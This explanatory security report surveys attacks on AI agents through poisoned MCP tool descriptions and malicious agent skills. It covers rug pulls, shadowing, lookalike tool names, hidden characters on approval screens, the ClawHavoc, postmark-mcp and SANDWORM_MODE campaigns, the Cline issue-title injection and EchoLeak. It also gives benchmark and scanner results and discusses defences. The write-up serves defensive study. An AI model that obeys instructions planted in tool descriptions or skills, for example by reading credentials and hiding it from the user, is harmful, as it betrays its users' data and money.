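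Rashidi reproduced this with a tool for listing files. When the test application first requested the server's list of tools, the tool's description was accurate. The second time, the description included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. The protocol did not require a new approval. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the application to refresh its copy of the list. A malicious server can skip the announcement, because an application that fetches the list again for any other reason still gets the new text.

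### A description that alters the use of another tool

In shadowing, the attacker controls one tool and writes its description to change how the model uses a different, trusted tool. Rashidi's example is a unit converter whose description contains an instruction to add the attacker as a hidden recipient whenever the model sends an email. The model sends the email with the real email tool, and a user who inspects that tool finds nothing wrong because the hostile text is in the converter's description.

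An attacker could use the same method on the office assistant to replace the account number in a payment. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of tampering as tool poisoning, and it makes up the largest group of their test cases.

### Imitation of a trusted tool's name

An attacker can also offer a tool with the same or nearly the same name as a trusted one. The user may see two similar entries, or only one if the application merges duplicates. The model has to choose between them by name and description, and if it picks the imitation, the attacker receives whatever the user meant for the real tool.

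An agent may choose a malicious tool even if the tool's description contains no hostile instruction. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, gave the coding application Cursor a malicious tool with nearly the same name as a harmless one. In one exchange, the researchers asked Cursor why it had used the harmless tool, and it replied that both had the same description and its choice was arbitrary. A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence, but the two descriptions Cursor quoted were identical, so it had little basis for choosing between them.

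### Results from MCPTox

Wang and colleagues collected 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers to measure how often models follow poisoned descriptions. For each test, they used language models to draft a poisoned tool and an innocent user request, then checked them by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. In each test, the model received the real server's tools along with the poisoned one, then the request.

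An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool in a way that would carry out the attacker's action. The attack success rate, which is the share of valid outputs in which this happened, averaged 36.5% over 20 model settings, with a maximum of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases. The refusal rate understates how often models were safe, because a model that ignores the hostile text and does what the user asked is also safe.

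Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, because they considered this easier to notice. The tool's description had still misled the model in those cases, so the success rate understates how often descriptions misled it. However, the tests ended with the model's tool call, which the user of a real application might have refused.

They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even when OpenAI released it, succeeded 61.8% of the time, one of the highest rates in the study.

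Hostile commands taken from ordinary prompt injection benchmarks almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. The model reads a tool description before the task begins, so a bare command there gives it no occasion to act, whereas a command in an email reaches it in the middle of a task. A model's low score on an injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a tool description written specifically as an attack.

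### Results from MCPSecBench

Yang and colleagues tested complete applications: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. They ran each attack 15 times on each application. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded with no added defence.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tool poisoning" (a description written to win selection) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
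| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Imitated tool name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated server name | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is not comparable with the 36.5% from MCPTox. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool description that fitted the user's request extremely well and measured whether the model preferred that tool to a harmless alternative. Models are supposed to pick the tool whose description fits best, which helps explain why all three applications failed every time.

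The shadowing figures also call for caution because the user's own prompt told the model to call a genuine checking tool and then a second tool, whose description made the model alter the result. Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's low rate to a limit on consecutive tool calls, not to any ability to detect the attack. Each attack was tested in 15 runs of a single scenario, so the percentages show that these attacks can work on real products but give only a rough idea of how often they would.

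Two add-on defences each cut the success rate of rug pull attacks on Claude Desktop to zero. On OpenAI's platform, the rate rose from 73.3% to 80% with one defence and to 93.3% with the other. These increases are one and three extra successes in 15 runs, so they may be chance, but there is no sign that the defences helped there.

### Seven applications and four poisoned tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how different applications handle the same hostile tool description. In November 2025, the researchers connected seven applications to a server with four poisoned tools. The tools were designed to read private files, record the user's other tool calls, create a link with a hidden destination, and download and run a script.

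| Application | Reading files | Recording tool use | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Prevented | Partial | Prevented | Prevented |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Succeeded |
| Continue | Prevented | Prevented | Partial | Prevented |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
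| Claude Code | Partial | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Prevented | Partial |

The applications prevented 16 of the 28 attacks, but their own checks contributed little to this. Five of the seven accepted tool descriptions without scanning them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial checks. Attacks often failed because the model refused, as in Claude Desktop. The deceptive link failed in Gemini CLI and Claude Code because a text terminal could not display it as a link. An application that depends on its model's refusals could become less safe when its developer changes the model.

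Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different applications. The results from applications that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 give this some support. But Cursor, which did worst, used its default mix of models, so the table doesn't show how much of its failure was due to the application.

The newest model named in these three studies is Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since made models more resistant to ordinary injection and may have done the same for poisoned descriptions, but these tests can't show whether they have.

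### Approval screens that omit what the model receives

If applications rarely check descriptions, the user's approval is the main safeguard. In July 2026, Rashidi tested whether an approval screen always shows the text that reaches the model. The study used eight techniques, including the poisoned parameter, the unit converter and the altered file-listing tool. A test application received each one over the real protocol and passed it through two simple defences, a filter for suspicious words and a simulated approval screen.

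All eight techniques got their content to the point where an application would pass it to the model. Four got past the filter. Seven were visible on the approval screen, where an attentive user could have caught them. The eighth was the only one to defeat both defences. It used characters that stay in the data but that common software does not display, so the user saw a short, harmless description while the application passed on a longer one.

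The results were the same with three libraries for building MCP servers, two of which belong to the same official development kit. This suggests that the gap comes from what the protocol leaves unspecified rather than from a bug in one library. However, Rashidi simulated the screen and did not test commercial applications or whether any model would obey the hidden text. The study therefore shows that such text can reach a model unseen, but not how often an attack would succeed.

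Huang and colleagues found a more ordinary version of the problem in Claude Desktop and Cline. Both displayed every argument of a proposed tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data could be out of view when the user clicked "Approve".

### Showing the full text

To deal with hidden text, Rashidi proposes that the approval screen show a visible placeholder for any character it can't draw, or reject the description. Software can do this reliably because it doesn't have to understand the text. The screen should also show parameter descriptions and default settings, since an attacker can use those too.

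This stops concealment. It gives the user a chance to notice poisoning and shadowing, but only if she reads everything, and Huang and colleagues point out that people who frequently approve tools tend to stop reading. A careful reader still has to judge whether a plausible request is normal. The office assistant's user might well accept a description instructing the agent to report each payment to a "reconciliation service" for accounting.

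### Fixing the approved text with a hash

An application can detect changes to a tool definition after the user approves it by using a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a text so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value. The application stores the hash of the approved definition. When the server later sends a definition, the application computes its hash and compares it with the stored one. If the two differ, the application blocks the tool until the user approves the new version.

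Rashidi notes that package managers already use this method for software dependencies. It reliably stops a rug pull that changes the description, provided that *d* includes the parameters and default settings as well as the main text. However, it also triggers another approval request whenever an honest developer fixes a typo, which adds to the fatigue that makes approvals unreliable.

A hash does not protect against a tool description that was already hostile when the user approved it. If the approval screen hid part of the text, the hash covers the hidden part too. It also cannot detect a change to the server's code if the description stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' rug pull test, the server was harmless in its first interactions and then began to steal data. An attacker could do this without changing the description.

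### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that lets applications verify who published a tool and detect changes to its definition. The publisher signs the whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, with a private key. The application verifies the signature with the publisher's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. It then asks the user to approve each new version, and asks again if the definition changes without a new version number.

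This stops anyone without the publisher's key from altering a definition or passing off their own as the publisher's. But an attacker can still sign a lookalike tool with their own key, and the signature will be valid. To protect against imitation, the application has to know which key belongs to which company, for example through a trusted registry, and warn about or block tools signed with unfamiliar keys. Bhatt and colleagues also leave each application to decide whether to accept an older signed version, which is a risk if that version had a known flaw.

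A signature on a tool description proves who signed it, but not that the description is harmless. The same is true of the signed model files that M3AAWG proposed. If a signed description turns out to be harmful, the firm knows whom to hold responsible and which key to block.

Signing a tool's definition also doesn't prevent changes to the code on its server. In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, the operator of a wallpaper tool changes that code so that the tool searches the user's documents, but keeps the same version number. If the operator also leaves the definition unchanged, its signature stays valid. ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the tool's technical interface, but the code's behavior can change while the interface stays the same. The list of permissions is more likely to work. The user approved internet access and changing the wallpaper, so an application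 that enforces those limits would block the search even if the signature were valid. Bhatt and colleagues provide a sample implementation but no measurements of how well it resists attack.

Applications can deal with exact copies of a name with less work. Rashidi recommends identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, so that an outside server can't replace the application's own file reader by registering a tool called "read_file". The scaffold can enforce this when it routes a call. But if both tools are in the context, a misleading description could still lead the model to call the wrong one.

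### Why skills are harder to check

An attacker can poison a skill's short description in the same way as a tool's. Hostile orders are harder to spot in the skill's full instructions, because those consist of orders the model is supposed to follow. A tool description should explain what the tool does, so an order to the model about something else looks out of place there.

Rashidi's word filter flags a text that contains both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term. It flagged none of 25 ordinary tool descriptions. But an honest skill for the office assistant might well state that the agent must never put a password in an email, and the filter would flag that skill because "must" and "password" are both on its lists.

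A scanner for skills therefore has to judge the purpose of an instruction. Suppose that two invoice-processing skills both tell the agent to email a copy of each paid invoice to an outside address. One address belongs to the firm's accountant and the other to an attacker. The wording may be otherwise identical, and nothing in either package shows whose address it is. The scanner would need to know who the accountant is, or let the user decide. A language model can make a better guess than a list of words, but it has to read the attacker's text, which may include an attempt to influence its verdict.

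Scanning the skill's code is still necessary, but it would miss the instruction about invoices, which uses the agent's own email tool and needs no script. An attacker can also split the attack between a script that uploads any file it receives and written instructions that choose the file. Each part might pass review on its own, so a reviewer has to consider them together.

Hashes and signatures work on skills much as they do on tool definitions, as long as they cover every file in the skill's folder. They fail if the instructions send the agent to a web page for the current procedure. Whoever runs that page can change what the agent reads without altering the skill, so a reviewer would have to reject the link or save a copy of the page in that folder.

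## Malicious servers, packages and skills in circulation

At least one published skill gets its instructions from a website. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill runs every few hours without supervision and replaces its instruction files whenever the site has a newer version. The researchers report no attack through it, but the site's operator could redirect every user's agent at once.

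Other skills, packages and MCP servers in public registries have been plainly malicious. Researchers have reported that between 0.16% and 11.9% of the skills they examined were malicious. The figures vary mainly because a few attackers upload in bulk and some researchers looked where those uploads were.

### From the author to the running agent

Suppose the office assistant's user wants a skill for processing invoices. An attacker can intervene when an author writes the skill, when a registry lists it, when the user installs it, when the author updates it, and when the user's agent loads it for an incoming invoice.

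| Stage | What normally happens | How an attacker can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Somebody writes the skill, often using other people's packages | Write a malicious skill, or poison a package that an honest skill depends on |
| Registry | A public site lists the skill | Publish under a name that resembles a trusted one |
| Installation | The user or her agent downloads the skill and anything it claims to need | Present malware as a prerequisite |
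| Update | A newer version replaces the old one | Turn malicious after gaining users, or steal an honest author's publishing credentials |
| Run time | The agent follows the instructions and runs the code | Change a web page or remote server that the skill relies on |

MCP servers take much the same route. Many arrive as packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

As with a rug pull, a careful check at installation can't catch a component that turns malicious a month later because its author sold it or had a password stolen.

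### What a skill adds to ordinary malware

A malicious package usually does its damage when somebody installs or loads it. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalSkillBench* that a malicious skill does its damage during a task the user has asked for. The attacker can therefore pass off each harmful step as part of the task, so that reading a password file looks like logging in and running an unknown program looks like setting up a helper.

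A malicious skill inherits the agent's access. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a skill named "email" that secretly copied every message to an attacker. An ordinary malicious package would first have to gain access to the mailbox, but an agent working as an office assistant is already logged in.

A skill can instruct the model as well as run code, and a few attackers have used this to change the agent itself. One skill in Guo and colleagues' collection altered the agent's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose to include collecting other agents' system prompts and spreading to those agents. Such attacks have no equivalent in ordinary packages, but they are rare so far. Guo and colleagues found 12 among 703 malicious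 skills.

Researchers disagree about how common prompt injection is in malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected it in 91% of the malicious skills they confirmed, whereas Guo and colleagues call it nearly absent from theirs. They are probably classifying the same trick differently. A typical malicious skill tells the agent or the user to install another program first. Snyk's scanner can count this deceptive instruction as prompt injection, but Guo and colleagues generally classify these skills by the malware that follows.

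### How many skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills from GitHub without vetting them. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, and 762 behaved in ways that called for review. Two reviewers then agreed that 157 were malicious.

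The security company Koi reported the highest share of malicious skills in *ClawHavoc* (2026), after auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw users. Snyk's researchers scanned a copy of the same registry in February and checked the flagged skills by hand. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own detector over seven registries and reviewed what it flagged.

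| Study | Registry and date | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 7.7% |

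One campaign explains most of the gap between the top and bottom of this table. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single operation, which it named ClawHavoc. Without those, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to what the large surveys found. (The large surveys have campaigns in them too. One actor published 54.1% of Liu and colleagues' malicious skills, and leaving those out would lower their share to about 0.07%.)

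Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during a test run of at most 60 seconds, and they rightly call their total of 157 a lower bound. They later examined a sample of the 4,130 suspicious skills that had passed, and 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130, it would add about 80 to the total. Most of the skills in the sample contained code that had not run in the time allowed. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

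Snyk found 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, while Koi found 341 there at about the same time, and the difference is hard to explain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who reported Snyk's figure, acknowledge that it is an undercount because they scanned only one scraped copy of the registry. They may also have applied a stricter test to each skill, whereas Koi treated 335 skills as one campaign because their tactics were nearly identical. Koi published the names of the skills it found, but Guo and colleagues note that Snyk withheld its samples, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

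The 1.9% is approximate because Snyk's study describes the 3,984 skills once as coming from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, and once as everything ever hosted on ClawHub. Snyk's automated scanners also found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and at least one less serious problem in 1,467. Many of the less serious findings concern careless handling of passwords or outside content by honest developers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the 1,467 as "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number that Snyk confirmed.

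A user's chance of installing something malicious depends on what they pick, so none of these shares measures it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. But on other occasions they have seen malicious skills with high download counts, and they warn that attackers can inflate those counts.

### A few campaigns behind most of the samples

The skills in the ClawHavoc campaign posed as things people search for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube tools. Another 29 used the name of ClawHub's own command-line software or a misspelling of it. The skills' documentation looked professional and told users to install another program first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi counted only the skills, so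 its total doesn't show how many people followed the instructions.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, its mirrors and code repository histories. Of these, 86.3% used fake prerequisites and 35% targeted cryptocurrency. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills.

The researchers' collection method probably exaggerates this concentration. They started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, which favours prolific attackers who had already been caught. But Koi audited a whole registry and found one campaign behind 98% of its cases, so the search method doesn't fully explain the pattern. With so few attackers responsible, a registry could remove most known malicious skills by banning a handful of accounts, and one new campaign could change all the percentages in a week.

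### postmark-mcp: an email tool that copied the mail

The package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark maintains an official MCP server but had not published it on npm. Someone else copied the official code and published it there under the same name. Koi noticed that version 1.0.16 contained one extra line, which added the package's developer as a hidden recipient of every email.

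The tool in this attack did what its description promised, and each message reached the person the user intended. The attack did not depend on misleading the model, and a firm that had scanned the description for hostile text or stored a hash of it would have found nothing wrong.

According to Koi, the developer built up trust over 15 clean versions before adding the line. Those versions spanned only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package first appeared on 15 September 2025 and turned malicious on 17 September. Users would therefore do better to check release dates than to count versions.

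Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the downloads were in active use. Koi admits that this is a guess. Paubox, another email company, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. Downloads include repeat installations and automated copies, so far fewer people could have sent real mail through the tool. Neither Koi nor Postmark identifies a victim. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding mail.

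### SANDWORM_MODE: npm packages that install an MCP server

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a group of npm packages with names similar to those of popular packages. Raj (2026) analysed them for Endor Labs in *SANDWORM_MODE*, using the example of suport-color, which imitates the widely used supports-color.

When a developer's program loaded the package, it searched the machine for publishing tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It then waited before starting its second stage, because automated analysis usually monitors a program for only a minute or two. In the second stage, it could spread by using a stolen npm token to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, or by adding a malicious dependency to the victim's code on GitHub.

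The second stage also wrote an MCP server to the developer's disk and registered it in the settings of any coding assistant it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Every tool on that server had a poisoned description containing instructions for the assistant to read the developer's keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the tool and not mention doing so. Even perfect review in a registry of MCP servers would not have helped, because the developer had not been looking for one.

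Raj's analysis doesn't show a complete theft through the assistant, though he describes it as a means of exfiltration. The server saved the credentials to a file on the same machine, and he found no code that sent the file anywhere. He suggests that the feature was unfinished or that the attacker planned to collect the file later. The malware had separate code for sending out the secrets it gathered directly.

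Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, and npm has since removed all the known ones. That speed doesn't show how many developers had already installed one. Removing the package would leave the MCP server in the assistant's settings, so an affected developer has to delete it there separately.

### Cline: from an issue title to a compromised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports posted on GitHub. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by posting a report, and the agent could run commands.

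The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) how an attacker could use it to reach Cline's users. The title of a report went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent ran his program every time. The agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases. That job held the publishing credentials, and altered files could pass to it from the agent.

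Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour. Cline also tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The new version was identical to the old one except that it also installed OpenClaw, and it remained available for about eight hours.

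The attacker probably got the token through the injection, but this is not certain. Khan calls it the most obvious path and found signs that somebody had tampered with the release job's files between 31 January and 3 February. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test and then exploited the sorting agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

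LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline and its estimate of about 4,000 downloads from another blog. The estimate is plausible, since Plate's *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026) reports 418,545 downloads of Cline's tool in the preceding month, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. But the number of downloads may differ from the number of machines, and "compromised" is a strong word for the unwanted installation of a legitimate program. Rizwan reports that nobody's data was taken. Plate considers the attack closer to a prank, although the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same people.

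### Pinning a version, and waiting

Pinning a component means installing one exact version and staying on it until someone approves another. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 or Cline at 2.2.3 would have avoided the bad release. Pinning doesn't protect against a skill that was malicious from its first version, and it can't keep the Moltbook skill at one version because that skill replaces its own files. It also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

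A firm can wait before approving an update. A one-day delay would have been enough in the Cline case. The public record of the postmark-mcp malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious version came out. A two-week delay would therefore have covered both cases. Waiting works only because other people install the update sooner or scan it, and a firm would want an exception for urgent fixes.

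### Records of origin

A record of origin is a signed statement that ties a published package to the source code and automated process that produced it. Cline's normal releases had such records, but version 2.3.0, which a different account published, had none. Plate argues that users should treat it as a warning when a record suddenly disappears, and that package managers should be able to block such updates. Few people could check for this by hand, because a typical project pulls in hundreds or thousands of packages indirectly.

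Cline's records did not prevent the attack because npm still accepted long-lived tokens alongside them. Cline has now abolished its own long-lived tokens, which closes the route the attacker used on 17 February. That change alone would not have stopped someone from tampering with the release job, because malicious code running inside the genuine job could produce a package with a valid record. Cline's decision to stop using shared temporary files in its release jobs addresses tampering more directly.

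A record of origin for postmark-mcp could have confirmed only that the package came from its developer. It would have helped a user who knew where Postmark keeps its code and compared that location with the one in the record.

### Keeping an inventory

An inventory is a list of every skill, server and package that an agent uses, with its version and source. Koi says MCP servers are usually missing from inventories because employees install them without telling the security team. Once someone detects malware by other means, a firm can use its inventory to find which machines to clean. This was important for postmark-mcp because installed copies kept running after the package disappeared from npm.

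The firm would have to compile the list from the assistants' settings to catch something like SANDWORM_MODE, because the malicious server appears in those settings but not in the record of what employees chose to install. For skills, the list should also include any web address from which the skill takes instructions or code.

### How well scanners work

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in 12 set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real attackers. A language model wrote another 3,214 to cover kinds of attack that are rare or unknown in practice, and 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. The table gives the results for six set-ups.

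| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | False alarms on harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
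| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. That description better fits AI-Infra-Guard, whose detection rate fell from 99.2% for malicious code to 74.8% for malicious instructions.

A false alarm rate of 23.4% is worse than it may sound, because most skills are harmless. Let *π* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of flagged skills that really are malicious is

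*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

With Sentry's rates and Snyk's estimate that 1.9% of skills are malicious, 7.5% of alerts would be real attacks. With Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.16%, the share would be 0.7%, or about 150 alerts for every real attack. The true share may be higher, because Guo and colleagues used the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as their harmless set, and popular skills may do more of the things that scanners flag. But no registry could have people review anything like 150 alerts for every real attack.

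The ranking changes on the 703 real skills. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of them and Snyk's scanner 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard fell to 74.0%. Most of these skills deliver known malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered known malware, but 9.1% of those that stole credentials by other means. The results on real skills are more relevant to a user worried about the campaigns now on ClawHub, but a registry deciding which scanner to rely on next year should give more weight to the full benchmark, because attackers can change methods once the current one stops working.

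Scanner makers' own results need similar care. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that two of their detectors fired on 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but they had found those skills by scanning for them. Wang and colleagues report that their detector had a 5% false alarm rate and an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.93 on a test set of 200 skills. When they ran it on the seven registries, it flagged only 620 of 150,108 skills, far fewer than a 5% false alarm rate would produce, and they confirmed 400 of those. The harmless skills in the test set were evidently harder to judge than average ones.

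### Review by registries

Some registries have begun to scan what they host. Wang and colleagues report that ClawHub uses VirusTotal and a system of its own. That should stop repeats of the known campaigns, though at least eight of the malicious skills that Snyk's researchers had confirmed were still available when they published. (It also makes VirusTotal's 0.1% false alarm rate less impressive. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from those that had passed ClawHub's screening, so VirusTotal may already have cleared them.)

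Registries can't rely on tools made for other purposes to detect malicious skills. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for ordinary packages and six defences against prompt injection. Most either missed the great majority of malicious skills or flagged nearly everything, and one flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Combining one tool of each kind raised the detection rate to as high as 100%, but the combinations with the highest detection rates also flagged most of the harmless skills.

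### What static scanning misses

A static scanner, which reads a skill's files without running them, can detect little when the attack consists of ordinary sentences. Cisco's rules caught 46.9% of attacks that used malicious code and 18.7% of those that used only instructions. Sentry's rules caught 5.1% of attacks in which the attacker had added one to three malicious sentences to an otherwise normal skill.

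Reviewing a skill's files can't detect malware stored elsewhere. ClawHavoc's malware was hosted on other websites, and the Windows version was in a password-protected archive that automated scanners couldn't open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of all skills on ClawHub, and 21% of the malicious ones, relied on outside material that could change after review.

Other attacks are visible but split across a skill's files. Wang and colleagues describe a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. Under its instructions, the agent prepares a bundle of files. Its configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and its script uploads the result. Each step is normal for a diagnostic tool, so the credential theft is apparent only when all three are read together.

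### Running a skill in isolation first

A registry or a firm can also run a skill in a sealed environment, with fake credentials, and watch what it does. This gives much stronger evidence than reading the files. Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their combined method flagged were malicious, compared with at most 1.1% of those flagged by static scanning alone.

The evidence is weaker for attacks that use instructions rather than code. In Guo and colleagues' tests, malicious code typically left seven separate traces, such as connections to the attacker's server. A changed goal or a biased answer left none, so a second language model had to judge those attacks from what the agent wrote.

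A test run also shows only what the skill does during the test. Liu and colleagues stopped after 60 seconds, and Guo and colleagues after six minutes. SANDWORM_MODE waited longer than most automated tests last, and a malicious invoice skill could wait until the firm's month-end payments. A registry with thousands of new skills to check has no practical way to keep each test running until then.

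## Why access to sensitive data and consequential actions raises the stakes

The expected loss from attacks on an agent is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that an attack misleads the agent during some period and *L* is the average loss when one does. Scanners, registries and better-trained models can all reduce *p*, but *L* depends mostly on what the agent has permission to read and do. The same hostile email might spoil a draft written by one assistant and empty a bank account controlled by another.

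### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this problem long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, which held usage statistics and the company's billing file. Ordinary users could not write to the billing file, but they could tell the compiler where to save debugging output. A user who gave the name of the billing file could make the compiler overwrite the billing records. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the operating system did check permissions, but it checked those of the compiler, which was allowed to write to the file.

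The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it used the system's authority to carry out a user's request. The office assistant is in the same position. It can log in to the firm's bank, which a stranger can't do. An unusual payee might trigger a fraud check, but nothing in the assistant's request shows that a stranger wanted the payment.

Engineers can fix the compiler by requiring anyone who names a file to supply their own permission to write to it. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, so the request would fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models are different because they are "inherently confusable". The model bases each tool call on its whole context, so the scaffold can't easily trace a call to whoever requested it. The NCSC advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact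 of an attack, and warns that a model may be the wrong choice for a system if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

One way to reduce the impact is to give a program only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. NIST notes that some organisations apply this principle to agents. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports a stronger version, in which a model has no more privileges than the parties interacting with it. This would be hard to apply to the office assistant. Its user may pay anyone she likes, but someone who emails her is arguably also interacting with the model and has no rights over the firm's money. On a strict reading, the assistant would lose its access to payments whenever it opened a supplier's invoice.

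### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. If it never reads untrusted content, the attacker's instructions don't reach it. If it has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it can't communicate externally, it might gather the firm's passwords into one file, but the file stays inside the firm.

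Tool descriptions, skills and stored notes have to count as untrusted content, as email does. A developer might have the assistant read web pages in one session and handle confidential files in another, so that no session has all three capabilities. But if the two sessions share a memory, a poisoned note can carry the attacker's instructions from the first to the second.

Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had seen, usually by closing the outward channel. Those fixes don't protect users who combine tools themselves. A user who gives an agent a file tool from one company and a web tool from another might give it all three capabilities, even if each tool is reasonably safe alone. An email tool that can read and send mail provides all three by itself, as did GitHub's official MCP server.

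#### EchoLeak

Developers may also overlook a way for data to leave the system, because any web request can carry data, including a request to load an image. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could not send email on its own, but researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract confidential data from it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sent an employee one email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The researchers got past all the filters Microsoft had in place to prevent this.

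This was indirect prompt injection. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, so the employee's access limited what the attack could expose. The same email would have put much more at risk in a finance director's inbox than in a new recruit's.
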